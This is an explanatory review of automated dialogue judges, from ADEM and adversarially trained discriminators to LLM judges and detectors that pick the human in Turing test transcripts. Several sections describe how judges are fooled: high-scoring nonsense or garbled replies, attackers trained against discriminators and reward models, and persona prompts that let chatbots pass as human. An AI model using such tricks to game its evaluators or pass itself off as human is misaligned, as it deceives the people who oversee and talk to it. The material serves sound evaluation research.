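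A student had meanwhile tested ADEM on 84 replies, sorted by hand into groups. Short replies averaged 3.5 whether or not they were relevant, while the real replies averaged 3.1. Lowe attributed this to the training data, in which short replies tended to be good because the poorly paid workers had written the shortest replies that would pass. His team had noticed the bias and tried to correct it by rebalancing the lengths, evidently without full success. Lowe recalled in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives* that other researchers also told him ADEM worked badly on their data.

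### Altered replies

In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues tested the model more systematically. They took Twitter conversations that people had rated 4 or higher on average, changed the last line in various ways and compared ADEM's scores before and after.

| Change to the reply | Expected effect on the score | ADEM's average score | Share of altered replies that beat the original |
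|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | Almost none | 2.85 | 64% |
| Most words replaced by synonyms | Almost none | 2.83 | 68% |
| Some words repeated at random | Lower | 2.70 | 38% |
| Words in random order | Much lower | 2.73 | 47% |
| Words in reverse order | Much lower | 2.75 | 49% |
| Only nouns kept | Much lower | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" used every time | Much lower | 3.18 | 87% |

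The scores for unaltered replies had a standard deviation of only 0.34, and the bad replies fell in the same range. Reversing every sentence did not change the average score. A narrow range would not be a fault by itself, since the unaltered replies were all good and a compressed scale can still rank replies correctly.

ADEM's individual scores also changed more than the averages suggest, and much of that change was for the wrong reasons. When Sai and colleagues repeated words at random, the new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the old ones. When they removed punctuation, the correlation was only 0.55, although people still gave a sample of those replies an average of 4.83 out of 5.

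They then searched for replies that ADEM would overrate. They used the model's internal weights to work out what vector would score between 4.6 and 4.9, and looked for messages with similar vectors among 470,000 from Twitter. ADEM gave the best matches an average of 3.62, and scoring the entire collection raised that to 3.93. Human raters gave the top-scoring replies an average of 1.9. In one conversation with someone getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to the real reply, a wish that the cold would clear up soon, and 3.9 to a message offering "an autographed one".

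### Replies that nobody rated

Part of the explanation lies in how ADEM calculates its score. Training on squared error punishes large misses most, so when a model is unsure, the safest prediction is close to the average. Lowe and colleagues had noticed this caution themselves. Sai and colleagues point to the formula as well. For a given context and reference, everything in it except the candidate's vector is fixed, so it reduces to

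score = **a**ᵀ**x** − b

Because this function is linear, a reply whose vector lies halfway between those of two others must get the average of their scores, regardless of what the reply means. The score also keeps rising as the vector moves in the direction of **a**, even far beyond the vectors of any replies that people rated.

Sai and colleagues suggest that a non-linear formula might do better. It would remove these particular constraints, but the ratings would still only show what the score should be for the replies that people rated. ADEM's vectors had 50 numbers each, so M and N together contained 5,000 weights, and Lowe and colleagues had 2,872 ratings for training. Many different settings of the weights would therefore fit the ratings equally well while giving different scores to other replies. The penalty on large weights determines which setting is chosen, but it has nothing to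 do with what makes a good reply.

Collecting more ratings helps, but the gap is enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words, nearly all of them nonsense. No worker had rated a reversed sentence, so nothing in training pushed its score down. The test replies came from the same four sources as the training replies, so the correlation of 0.44 couldn't reveal this weakness either.

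Models can also be trained on bad replies, but they may learn to reject only the kind they have seen. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), several trained models were very good at rejecting randomly chosen replies, but all of them were less accurate on irrelevant replies that people had written to fool such models.

### Training a judge against an attacker

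Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, automated the search for bad examples. They returned to judging whether a person or a machine wrote a reply, rather than predicting its rating. Their method, the Adversarial Turing Test (ATT), trains a discriminator against an attacker, a second model that learns to write replies the discriminator accepts as human. The discriminator is first trained to prefer people's replies on Reddit to those of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. The attacker starts as a copy of DialoGPT.

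Each round begins with an attack. The attacker writes several replies to the same message, and the discriminator gives each a score between 0 and 1. The reward for a reply is its score minus the average for that message. If three replies score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the rewards are −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write replies like the third and less likely to write replies like the first two. The attack ends when the discriminator's accuracy falls below a set threshold or the attacker has used up its allotted training steps.

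In the defence phase that follows, the discriminator trains on the attacker's latest replies as new examples of machine writing, along with examples from DialoGPT and every earlier attacker. Training stops once the discriminator's accuracy is above a second threshold on each of these sets, or after a maximum number of steps. Gao and colleagues then reset the attacker to its original state and start the next round.

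The reset matters because early attackers succeed with gibberish, and a model that has learned to write gibberish is hard to steer back to fluent English. When asked "Why does anything exist?", the attacker in round 5 began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". The attacker in round 40 began "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no", which a careless human could have written.

Left to itself, the attacker tends to find one reply that works for almost any message, and the discriminator then learns little beyond rejecting that reply. Gao and colleagues countered this with a second classifier that separates real replies from randomly chosen ones, and made the overall score the geometric mean of the two:

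score = √(human-likeness × relevance)

An all-purpose reply might score 0.9 for human-likeness but 0.01 for relevance. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.46, so the attacker gets little reward unless its reply also fits the message. Gao and colleagues randomly varied the attacker's sampling temperature to produce a wider range of attacks.

From about the 30th round on, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% after each new attack. Gao and colleagues then compared the full method with three alternatives: their initial discriminator, a version with neither the resets nor the pool of old attacks, and a version without the relevance score. The table gives the accuracy of each. In the table, "Parrot" is a program that repeats a line from the conversation, and GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

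| Source of machine replies | Starting discriminator | No resets or old attacks | No relevance score | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, greedy decoding | 81% | 54% | 63% | 88% |
| DialoGPT, sampling | 46% | 48% | 60% | 70% |
| Most successful trained attacker | 52% | 41% | 35% | 85% |
| GPT-3, greedy decoding | 70% | 78% | 73% | 86% |
| GPT-3, sampling | 46% | 59% | 55% | 63% |
| Parrot | 98% | 82% | 55% | 97% |

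Both additions appear to matter. Without the resets and the old attacks, the discriminator lost its ability to recognise earlier attackers as it learned to stop the latest one. Without the relevance score, a new attacker could easily fool it.

### Attackers from outside the training

The largest gain, from 52% to 85%, was against attackers of the kind the discriminator had trained on, and its training data also included DialoGPT's replies. It had not trained on GPT-3's replies, so the improvement there is evidence that some of the benefit carried over to a new model, though the discriminator was still wrong about more than a third of the sampled GPT-3 replies. Parrot was also new, but the starting discriminator already detected it 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

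Neither GPT-3 nor Parrot was trained to fool this discriminator. The models that were trained to fool it all started from DialoGPT, learned from the same kind of reward and had a limited number of training steps. The 75% floor is therefore good evidence that another attacker of this type would fail within the same limits, but weak evidence about an attacker that starts from a different model or searches for longer.

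Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, tried such an attacker on the discriminator that Gao and colleagues had released. They trained a different chatbot on three other collections of conversations to raise the discriminator's score. In each collection, the chatbot learned to answer every message with the same reply, much of it garbled, which scored far higher than human replies did. The relevance score was supposed to prevent this kind of all-purpose attack. The discriminator also gave low scores to the human replies in these collections, perhaps because it had learned how people write on Reddit in particular. Copying the conversation back failed against the discriminator, as the Parrot result would predict, but worked on the other models that Deriu and colleagues tested.

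Gao and colleagues did not compare their scores with human ratings, so even a discriminator that no attacker could fool would have needed a separate check before anyone used it to measure quality.

### What replaced these models

Large language models prompted to act as judges have since taken over most of this work. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as a promising way to come close to the depth of human evaluation, and *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) describes them as a workable substitute for human evaluation at scale. Developers can give these judges criteria in plain words instead of collecting thousands of ratings.

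Language models prompted to act as judges don't always agree with people more closely than ADEM did. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), scores from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings of a reply's intention and style, even after extensive work on the prompt. ADEM's 0.44 came from different conversations and a different question, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The newer test also had only 50 samples, so the true correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. *SIT-Eval* (2026) also calls the reliability of such judges a continuing concern, and first tests its judge on dialogues whose correct verdict is already known.

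Automatic judges have changed more than the methods used to check them. A 2025 competition for such judges, described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), still ranked entries by how well their scores correlated with human ratings, although the conversations now came from systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *MEDAL* (2025) points out that several older English test sets contain no replies from large language models.

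Researchers still use both of the older techniques. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* trains a model to predict ratings, as Lowe and colleagues did, but takes the ratings from several language models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies the cycle of attack and retraining to reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer and supply the reward when developers train a language model. In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 examples built from successful attacks to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds because their own attack no longer worked, so it is unclear how well the final model would resist other attacks.

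## Automated judges of which speaker is human

Researchers have also given language models the original job of a Turing test judge, which is to decide which speaker is human. The idea of a machine judge is older than today's language models and began as a way to study how people judge.

### The inverted Turing test

The cognitive scientist Stuart Watt proposed the *inverted Turing test* in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). He argued that the ordinary test relies on naive psychology, the natural human ability to understand other people and predict what they will do. People use the same ability to decide whether something has a mind. They look for similarities to themselves, and they readily attribute thoughts and feelings to things that have none. A verdict in a Turing test therefore depends partly on the judge's psychology. *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998) suggests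 that intelligence may be a joint property of a system and its observer.

In the inverted Turing test, a machine takes the judge's place and passes if it judges as people do. It should find no difference between two humans, or between a human and a machine that passes the ordinary test, but it should identify the machines that human judges can identify. A judge that also identifies machines that fool people therefore fails. This standard suits a test of humanlike psychology, but not a test of how accurate a judge is.

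Watt anticipated the objection that a program could fake the right behaviour. He replied that it is trivial to fake an inability to tell humans from machines, but hard to fake an ability as good as a person's, because this seems to require the same knowledge and skill as passing the ordinary test. He accepted that a critical interrogator with unlimited time could probably examine a machine's naive psychology within the ordinary test, but doubted that people could stay critical enough, because they so readily attribute minds to things.

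The psychologist Robert French replied that a mindless program could pass. His later review, *The Turing Test* (French, 2000), describes material that such a program could use. An interrogator draws up a long list of odd questions and first puts them to a representative sample of the population. For example, people rate from 0 to 10 how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a computer company, or as the name of air-filled bags that people tie to their feet to cross swamps. People answer from unconscious associations built up through experience, and a machine without that experience would probably answer differently.

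A program without a mind could use such a list. It could put the questions to both witnesses, add up how far each one's ratings were from the human averages, and name the witness with the larger total as the machine. The survey respondents would have supplied all the knowledge that Watt thought a judge would need.

French's argument shows that a machine can judge well without understanding people, so passing the inverted test is not good evidence of naive psychology. The argument does not refute Watt's point that human judges' verdicts depend partly on their own psychology. It also suggests that a fairly crude program might be enough for anyone who only needs a judge. However, French's program has to ask its own questions, whereas the experiments described here gave language models finished conversations.

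### Reading other people's conversations

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen in which people questioned one witness at a time. Half the witnesses were human, and the rest were ELIZA or versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with various prompts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then judged each transcript separately, giving a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. In a parallel study, 109 psychology students each judged 50 of the transcripts.

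| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People who had asked the questions | 64.8% |
| Students reading the transcripts | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 reading the transcripts | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 reading the transcripts | 31.4% |

Both models did much worse than guessing. GPT-4 judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human 71% of the time, but judged real people to be human only 35% of the time. Reversing all its verdicts would have made it right 63.6% of the time, nearly as often as the original interrogators. GPT-4 had evidently detected some difference between humans and machines but confused which was which. Watt had worried that a machine would have an unfair advantage in judging its own kind, as someone might with an identical twin, but in this experiment GPT-4 was at a disadvantage.

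The students made the same mistake to a lesser degree, judging the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time and real people 58% of the time. Both language models identified ELIZA as a machine every time, while the students did so 85% of the time.

The gap between the students and the original interrogators suggests, but doesn't prove, that asking the questions helps. The interrogators found the study through social media and the students took part for course credit, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation. The interrogators could also see how long a witness took to reply. Students did worse on longer transcripts, perhaps because interrogators had ended some conversations early after getting a revealing answer.

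Rathi and colleagues reported no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and the students. They give a p-value of 0.81, but their test statistic of 1.75 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so the 12-point gap may well be real. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36% to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in sequence and could see its earlier verdicts, though it received no feedback. With only 50 transcripts, 58% is still within the range expected from guessing. Rathi and colleagues say this matched the students' accuracy of 58.2%, but the students achieved that figure on human witnesses alone.

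GPT-4 and the students gave the same verdict 56% of the time, not much above chance. Rathi and colleagues concluded that any model of mind these systems have must be systematically different from a human one. But the students agreed with the original interrogators only 55% of the time, so such disagreement doesn't distinguish a machine judge from a human one. The students and models gave very similar reasons for their verdicts. For both, the most common reasons for a "human" verdict were plausible answers and an informal tone.

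### Judging by word probabilities

A program can also look for machine-written text without considering what it means. A language model chooses each *token*, a word or part of a word, according to its probability, so its text tends to consist of fairly probable tokens. A second language model, the *scoring model*, can measure this by averaging the logarithm of each token's probability given everything before it:

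L = (1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A message with a high L is predictable and therefore more likely to be machine-written. The weakness of this measure is that people also write predictable things, especially in small talk. A second measure, called *curvature*, compares a message with slightly altered copies of itself:

curvature = L(message) − average L(altered copies)

Almost any small change to a message written by a language model tends to make it less probable, so the curvature is high. Changes to a message written by a person are more likely to raise its probability, so the average drop is smaller.

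Rathi and colleagues tried both measures on their 500 transcripts, using a small scoring model with 125 million parameters. Average probability classified 62% of the transcripts correctly and curvature 69%, which was higher than the original interrogators' accuracy. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the human/machine cut-off that worked best on the same transcripts. Average probability correctly classified only 47% of the transcripts from the best GPT-4 witness, whose messages were about as predictable as people's. Curvature was higher on average for every type of machine witness than for humans, but individual scores varied too much to classify transcripts reliably. The researchers considered 69% too low for practical use because such a detector would label many people as machines.

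### Newer judges, given two transcripts

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested a much newer set of judges on 557 games from Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment. Each judge saw an interrogator's two conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to say which witness was human. The prompt told the language models to ignore the interrogator's messages and warned them that the differences might be very subtle.

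The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text. It estimates the probability that a human wrote a text, so the researchers treated the transcript with the higher probability as its choice. GPTZero was right 89.4% of the time when it read only the witnesses' messages and 86.2% when it read the whole conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 77.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 75.9%. The people who had conducted the conversations were right in only 54.6% of these games.

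The best models here did far better than the original interrogators, even though they could only read the answers to questions someone else had chosen. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, the models had done far worse than the interrogators. Older and smaller models still did badly here. GPT-4 scored 48.3% and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.0%, both consistent with guessing, while GPT-3.5 scored 39.9%, clearly worse than guessing.

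Extra reasoning before the verdict made little difference. Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% with none and 77.9% with the maximum. GPT-5.4 went from 64.5% to 68.2% when it reasoned more, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.2% to 58.4%. Longer conversations didn't consistently help either. GPTZero's accuracy was fairly stable across conversation lengths, while the two leading language models' accuracy varied more, without a clear trend.

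Some of GPTZero's success came from having two transcripts to compare. When it had to label each witness's messages separately, it was right only 77.4% of the time. The standard model of such judgements shows why. Suppose that the scores for humans and machines follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. Then the best possible accuracies are

one transcript at a time: Φ(d/2)

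two transcripts side by side: Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. An accuracy of 77.4% on single transcripts implies that *d* is about 1.5, which predicts about 86% on pairs. Most of the 12-point gain therefore needs no explanation beyond the change of task. Someone checking a single suspicious account online has no human transcript to set beside it, so the lower figure is the better guide to that use.

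### Opposite weaknesses

The overall scores hide large differences between witnesses. Just under half of the machine witnesses had used Jones and Bergen's persona prompt.

| Judge | All 557 pairs | With persona (271) | Without persona (286) | ELIZA only (61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89.4% | – | – | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 57.6% | 93.4% | 100% |
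| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 39.9% | 68.5% | – |

GPTZero identified ELIZA as the machine in only 59% of 61 pairs, which is within the range expected from guessing. ELIZA is obviously a machine to any reader, because it keeps turning the other speaker's words into questions and stock remarks. But a programmer wrote those remarks, so they lack the statistical patterns that GPTZero detects. *Inverse Turing Bench* concludes that GPTZero is better described as a detector of language models than of AI. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time, presumably because its answers made little sense.

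The persona prompt had the opposite effect. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same, while Opus 4.6 fell from 95.8% without a persona to 59.0% with one, and GPT-5.5 fell from 93.4% to 57.6%. Excluding ELIZA, one of the witnesses without a persona, would lower the two models' no-persona accuracy only to 94.7% and 91.6%, so ELIZA doesn't explain the drop. With the persona, both models still did slightly better than guessing and better than the human interrogators, who picked the machine as the human in about 60% of those games.

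The prompt described a rather nerdy 19-year-old who didn't know much about the world and didn't try hard to seem human. Its instructions were to leave out apostrophes and full stops, keep most replies under five words, and use slang without overdoing it. These remove many of the clues a reader might use, because a five-word reply about a video game contains little that could be incoherent, too polished or too knowledgeable. The instructions also produce the informal tone that both students and language models took as a sign of a human in Rathi and colleagues' study.

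*Inverse Turing Bench* explains the pattern as a difference between statistical judges, which look for traces of how a language model chooses words, and semantic judges, which assess whether the answers are coherent and plausible. A persona can change what a model says and how it sounds without removing those traces. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment tested it only indirectly. The prompt asked the language-model judges for a verdict without reasons, so their reliance on meaning is inferred from where they succeeded and failed. The researchers analysed the judges' errors in more detail but withheld the results so that developers couldn't tailor their systems to the benchmark.

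The evidence that statistical judges can resist persona prompts also comes from a single product, GPTZero. DetectGPT, an open program based on the curvature measure, scored 46.3% on the same pairs, no better than guessing. It used the same small scoring model as Rathi and colleagues, who had obtained 69% with curvature on older witnesses. Measuring token probabilities is therefore not enough to match GPTZero's results. GPTZero's training on the output of popular language models may account for much of the difference, which would also explain why it failed on a program as unusual as ELIZA.

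Since the two kinds of judge fail on different witnesses, a combination might do better than either. *Inverse Turing Bench* suggests trying this but doesn't test it. The result would depend on how they were combined. Averaging their verdicts might help with ELIZA, but it could be less accurate than GPTZero alone on witnesses with a persona.

The mix of witnesses also affects the ranking. Opus 4.6 would have scored about 96% with no persona prompts and might have come first. It would have scored 59%, far behind GPTZero, if persona prompts had been used throughout. Someone trying to pass off a machine as human will probably use a persona, so the 59% is more relevant to deliberate deception than the overall 77.9%.

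### What the benchmark leaves uncertain

The best judges were newer than the machines they judged. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 may have been trained on text by GPT-4.5, GPT-4o or LLaMA and learned to recognise it. GPT-4, which is older than all the language models it judged, did no better than guessing, but it is also a weaker model, so either age or ability could explain its result. To separate the two, researchers would have to test the new judges on witnesses from their own generation. Models may always become easier to detect once they are a year or two old, while the newest ones remain hard to detect.

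The transcripts also contain patterns that a simple program can learn. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model for classifying text, on nine tenths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every pair. It was right 78.5% of the time, about as often as Opus 4.6. Vocabulary alone wasn't enough, since a classifier that used only the frequency of the witnesses' words scored 47.0%.

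DistilBERT had an advantage over the other judges because it had seen labelled examples of these witnesses. There were only six kinds of machine witness, and the two with personas shared a prompt. DistilBERT may simply have learned their habits, which would be of little use against other machines. It also read the interrogators' messages, which may have contained clues, since people may react differently to a machine's answers. *Inverse Turing Bench* warns that its scores are meaningful only for judges that haven't trained on the transcripts. That is hard to enforce on a public leaderboard because anyone can download the conversations.

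Human interrogators chose all the questions and knew that one witness was a machine. Their transcripts may therefore contain more useful clues than a conversation in which nobody suspects anything, although most of these interrogators made small talk. The judges could only read the transcripts, not follow up on a suspicious answer. Automated interrogators can ask follow-up questions, so they might do better on the same witnesses.

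### Judges that listen to speech

Machine judges did much worse in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with recorded speech. Volunteers talked with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, for 20 to 60 seconds about everyday topics. The researchers mixed these recordings with conversations between two people and with scripted dialogues read by text-to-speech programs. In a game, people listened to a recording and said whether the second speaker was human. Nine models that accept audio did the same task.

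| Judge | Two people | Person and speech system | Text-to-speech | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 85% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 96% | 27% | 1% | 41% |
| Average of the nine models | 62% | 40% | 31% | 45% |

The 45% average is hard to interpret on its own because two thirds of the recordings contained a machine, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, more than any of the nine models. With human and machine recordings weighted equally, the models averaged 49% and people averaged 72%. The models were close to guessing overall, and several gave almost the same answer every time, including GPT-4o Audio, which nearly always answered "human", and SeaLLMs-Audio, which nearly always answered "machine".

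The results for speech and text are compatible, partly because the useful clues differed. Raters scored the recordings on 18 qualities, and the speech systems came close to people in logic, memory and pronunciation but differed mainly in how they sounded. Their rhythm and stress were too regular, their voices showed little emotion, and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. They were also excessively agreeable. People are used to hearing such differences, while the audio models apparently made poor use of them. The text experiment had no sound, and a persona prompt had removed many of the clues in the words. This helps explain why people did so much worse with text, even though the text interrogators could ask questions and the listeners couldn't.

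The judges and the tasks also differed. Most of the audio models were smaller or older than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and several older or smaller judges did no better than guessing on text either. The audio judges heard one conversation at a time, without a human one for comparison. People also caught the speech systems more easily, taking each for human in only 7% to 31% of judgements, even though some systems were told to play a human role or sound more human. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and those least familiar were right 64% of the time.

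Machines can judge speech well with the right training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine models, to predict the human ratings on the 18 qualities. A simple classifier then combined the predicted ratings into a verdict, so that a user could see which qualities led to it. The new judge was right 96% of the time, compared with 42% for the original model. A version with more conventional extra training reached only 57%, which suggests that the detailed ratings helped.

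The trained judge also caught 93% of the text-to-speech dialogues, although it had not trained on any. It was right at least 95% of the time on three other collections, with 64 dialogues from each, but two of these contained only human speech and the third only synthesised dialogues. The conversations with speech systems in its main test came from the same nine systems it had trained on. Its accuracy on a new conversational speech system is unknown, and GPTZero's trouble with ELIZA is a reason not to assume it would be as high.

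## Language models as judges of answer quality

Most of the judges described so far had to identify which speaker was human. People who build assistants usually need to know which of two answers is better, and for this they often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to assess another model's output.

### What the judge sees and what it returns

The judge's prompt contains instructions, the user's request or the whole conversation, and one or more answers. In a *pairwise* comparison, the judge gets two answers labelled A and B and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *scoring*, it gets one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. With a *rubric*, it rates how well the answer meets each criterion in a list, such as "tells the patient when to see a doctor", and a program adds up the points.

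Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 systems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that scoring each answer on its own avoids this problem but may miss subtle differences, and that scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Many benchmarks compromise by comparing every system with one fixed baseline.

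A wrong answer in the prompt can mislead the judge. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to maths questions in 14 of 20 judgements, although it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to work out the solution before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, and then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3. The judge in Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, is also told to write its own answer first (*Behind Aggregate Scores*, 2026).

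The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order reversed, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still uses this rule. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues analysed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), instead puts the answers in random order and records the probability that the judge gives to each verdict.

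### From verdicts to a ranking

The usual way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every system a strength *s* and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three assistants, A, B and C, 30 times. A program then finds the strengths that make the judge's verdicts most probable, which in this example are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

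| Pair | Judge's verdicts | Predicted from the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 23–7 | 20–10 |
| B against C | 23–7 | 20–10 |
| A against C | 21–9 | 24–6 |

At the best fit, each assistant's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which are 44 for A, 30 for B and 16 for C. The predictions for individual pairs don't match the results, because C did better against A than its results against B would suggest, and a model with one number per assistant can't represent that. Ties usually count as half a win for each side. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where doubling the strength adds about 120 points, so A would be about 240 points ahead of C.

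The model is more useful when some pairs have met more often than others, because it accounts for each opponent's strength. When every pair has met equally often, counting wins gives the same order. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* uses the model to rank assistants by their users' votes.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic case for LLM judges, using human verdicts from two sources. The first, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories. An example is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, followed by a request to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. When the researchers gave the GPT-4 judge the two parts in separate prompts, it had trouble finding the assistant's earlier answer, so they put the full conversations from both assistants in a single prompt. The second source, Chatbot Arena, is a website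 where users put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, gave about 3,000 verdicts. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including comparisons in which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed, and so omit more than a third of the cases. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

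GPT-4's 85% agreement with people doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person. Suppose that for each question, 85% of people prefer the same one of two answers. A judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). GPT-4's agreement with people also varied with the gap between the two systems, from nearly 100% when one was far better to about 70% when they were closely matched, which is when developers mostly need a judge.

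### The benchmarks in use in 2026

MT-Bench soon became so easy that it could not reliably separate good systems. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), from the group behind Chatbot Arena, reported that MT-Bench could distinguish only 22.6% of pairs of leading models with 95% confidence, compared with 87.4% for the first version of Arena-Hard. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, language models also selected Arena-Hard's questions from collections of real users' requests.

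*JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running such tests, lists the judges that several benchmarks use by default. AlpacaEval's details come from Dubois and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Material | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 coding and maths requests, 250 creative writing requests | Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard, GPT-4.1 by default in the code |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 498 requests in each of 23 languages | GPT-4o |
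| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions with a follow-up | GPT-4 |

Only MT-Bench goes beyond a single request. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a new model, adds MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations.

Two Arena-Hard scores may not be comparable if they come from different judges or if only one is adjusted for *style control*, a correction for length and formatting. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) use GPT-4.1 as the judge and leave out the correction. The official leaderboard uses another judge and applies it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports corrected scores.

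These judges are also old. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on *JudgeBench* (2024), where one of the two answers is objectively correct. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, picked the correct answer 75% of the time, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. Switching to a better judge would mean that new scores could not be compared with earlier ones.

Human voting continues alongside the automated benchmarks. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, added new models to its leaderboards in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

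### Noise and favouritism

A judge's systematic errors matter most when they favour a particular system. Suppose people would prefer system A to system B in 70% of comparisons. A judge ignores the content half the time and picks whichever answer comes first, but otherwise chooses as people would. If each system comes first equally often, this bias favours neither, and A wins 60% of comparisons (half of 50% plus half of 70%). A still wins, but its lead over 50% has halved, so developers need roughly four times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A is better.

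Another judge is biased toward long answers, and B's answers are long, which lowers A's win rate by 25 percentage points, to 45%. A therefore loses overall, and more comparisons would only make this wrong result look more certain.

### Answer order

Zheng and colleagues suspected that order bias comes from the training data or from how language models process text from left to right, but they didn't test either explanation. When they showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, its verdicts were consistent 65% of the time. The first version of Claude was consistent 24% of the time and otherwise almost always chose the first answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes close comparisons like these as the hardest case, with the bias strongest when the answers are similar in quality.

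A judge that changes its verdict when two answers swap places may be influenced by their order or just unsure. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell the difference. If a judge picks its favoured answer with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. A higher rate therefore suggests that order affects the verdicts. The researchers tested judges from four families of freely available models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) on 194 prompts. Swapping the answers changed 55.4% of all verdicts and 78.8% of Gemma's. Gemma's figure is the rate a judge would produce if it ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time.

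Those models are fairly old, and some newer judges do much better. Norman and colleagues measured how far each position's share of wins was from 50% on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, and the results might differ with it on. Qwen 3 8B made the same mistake each time it judged the same pairs, so it was also among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

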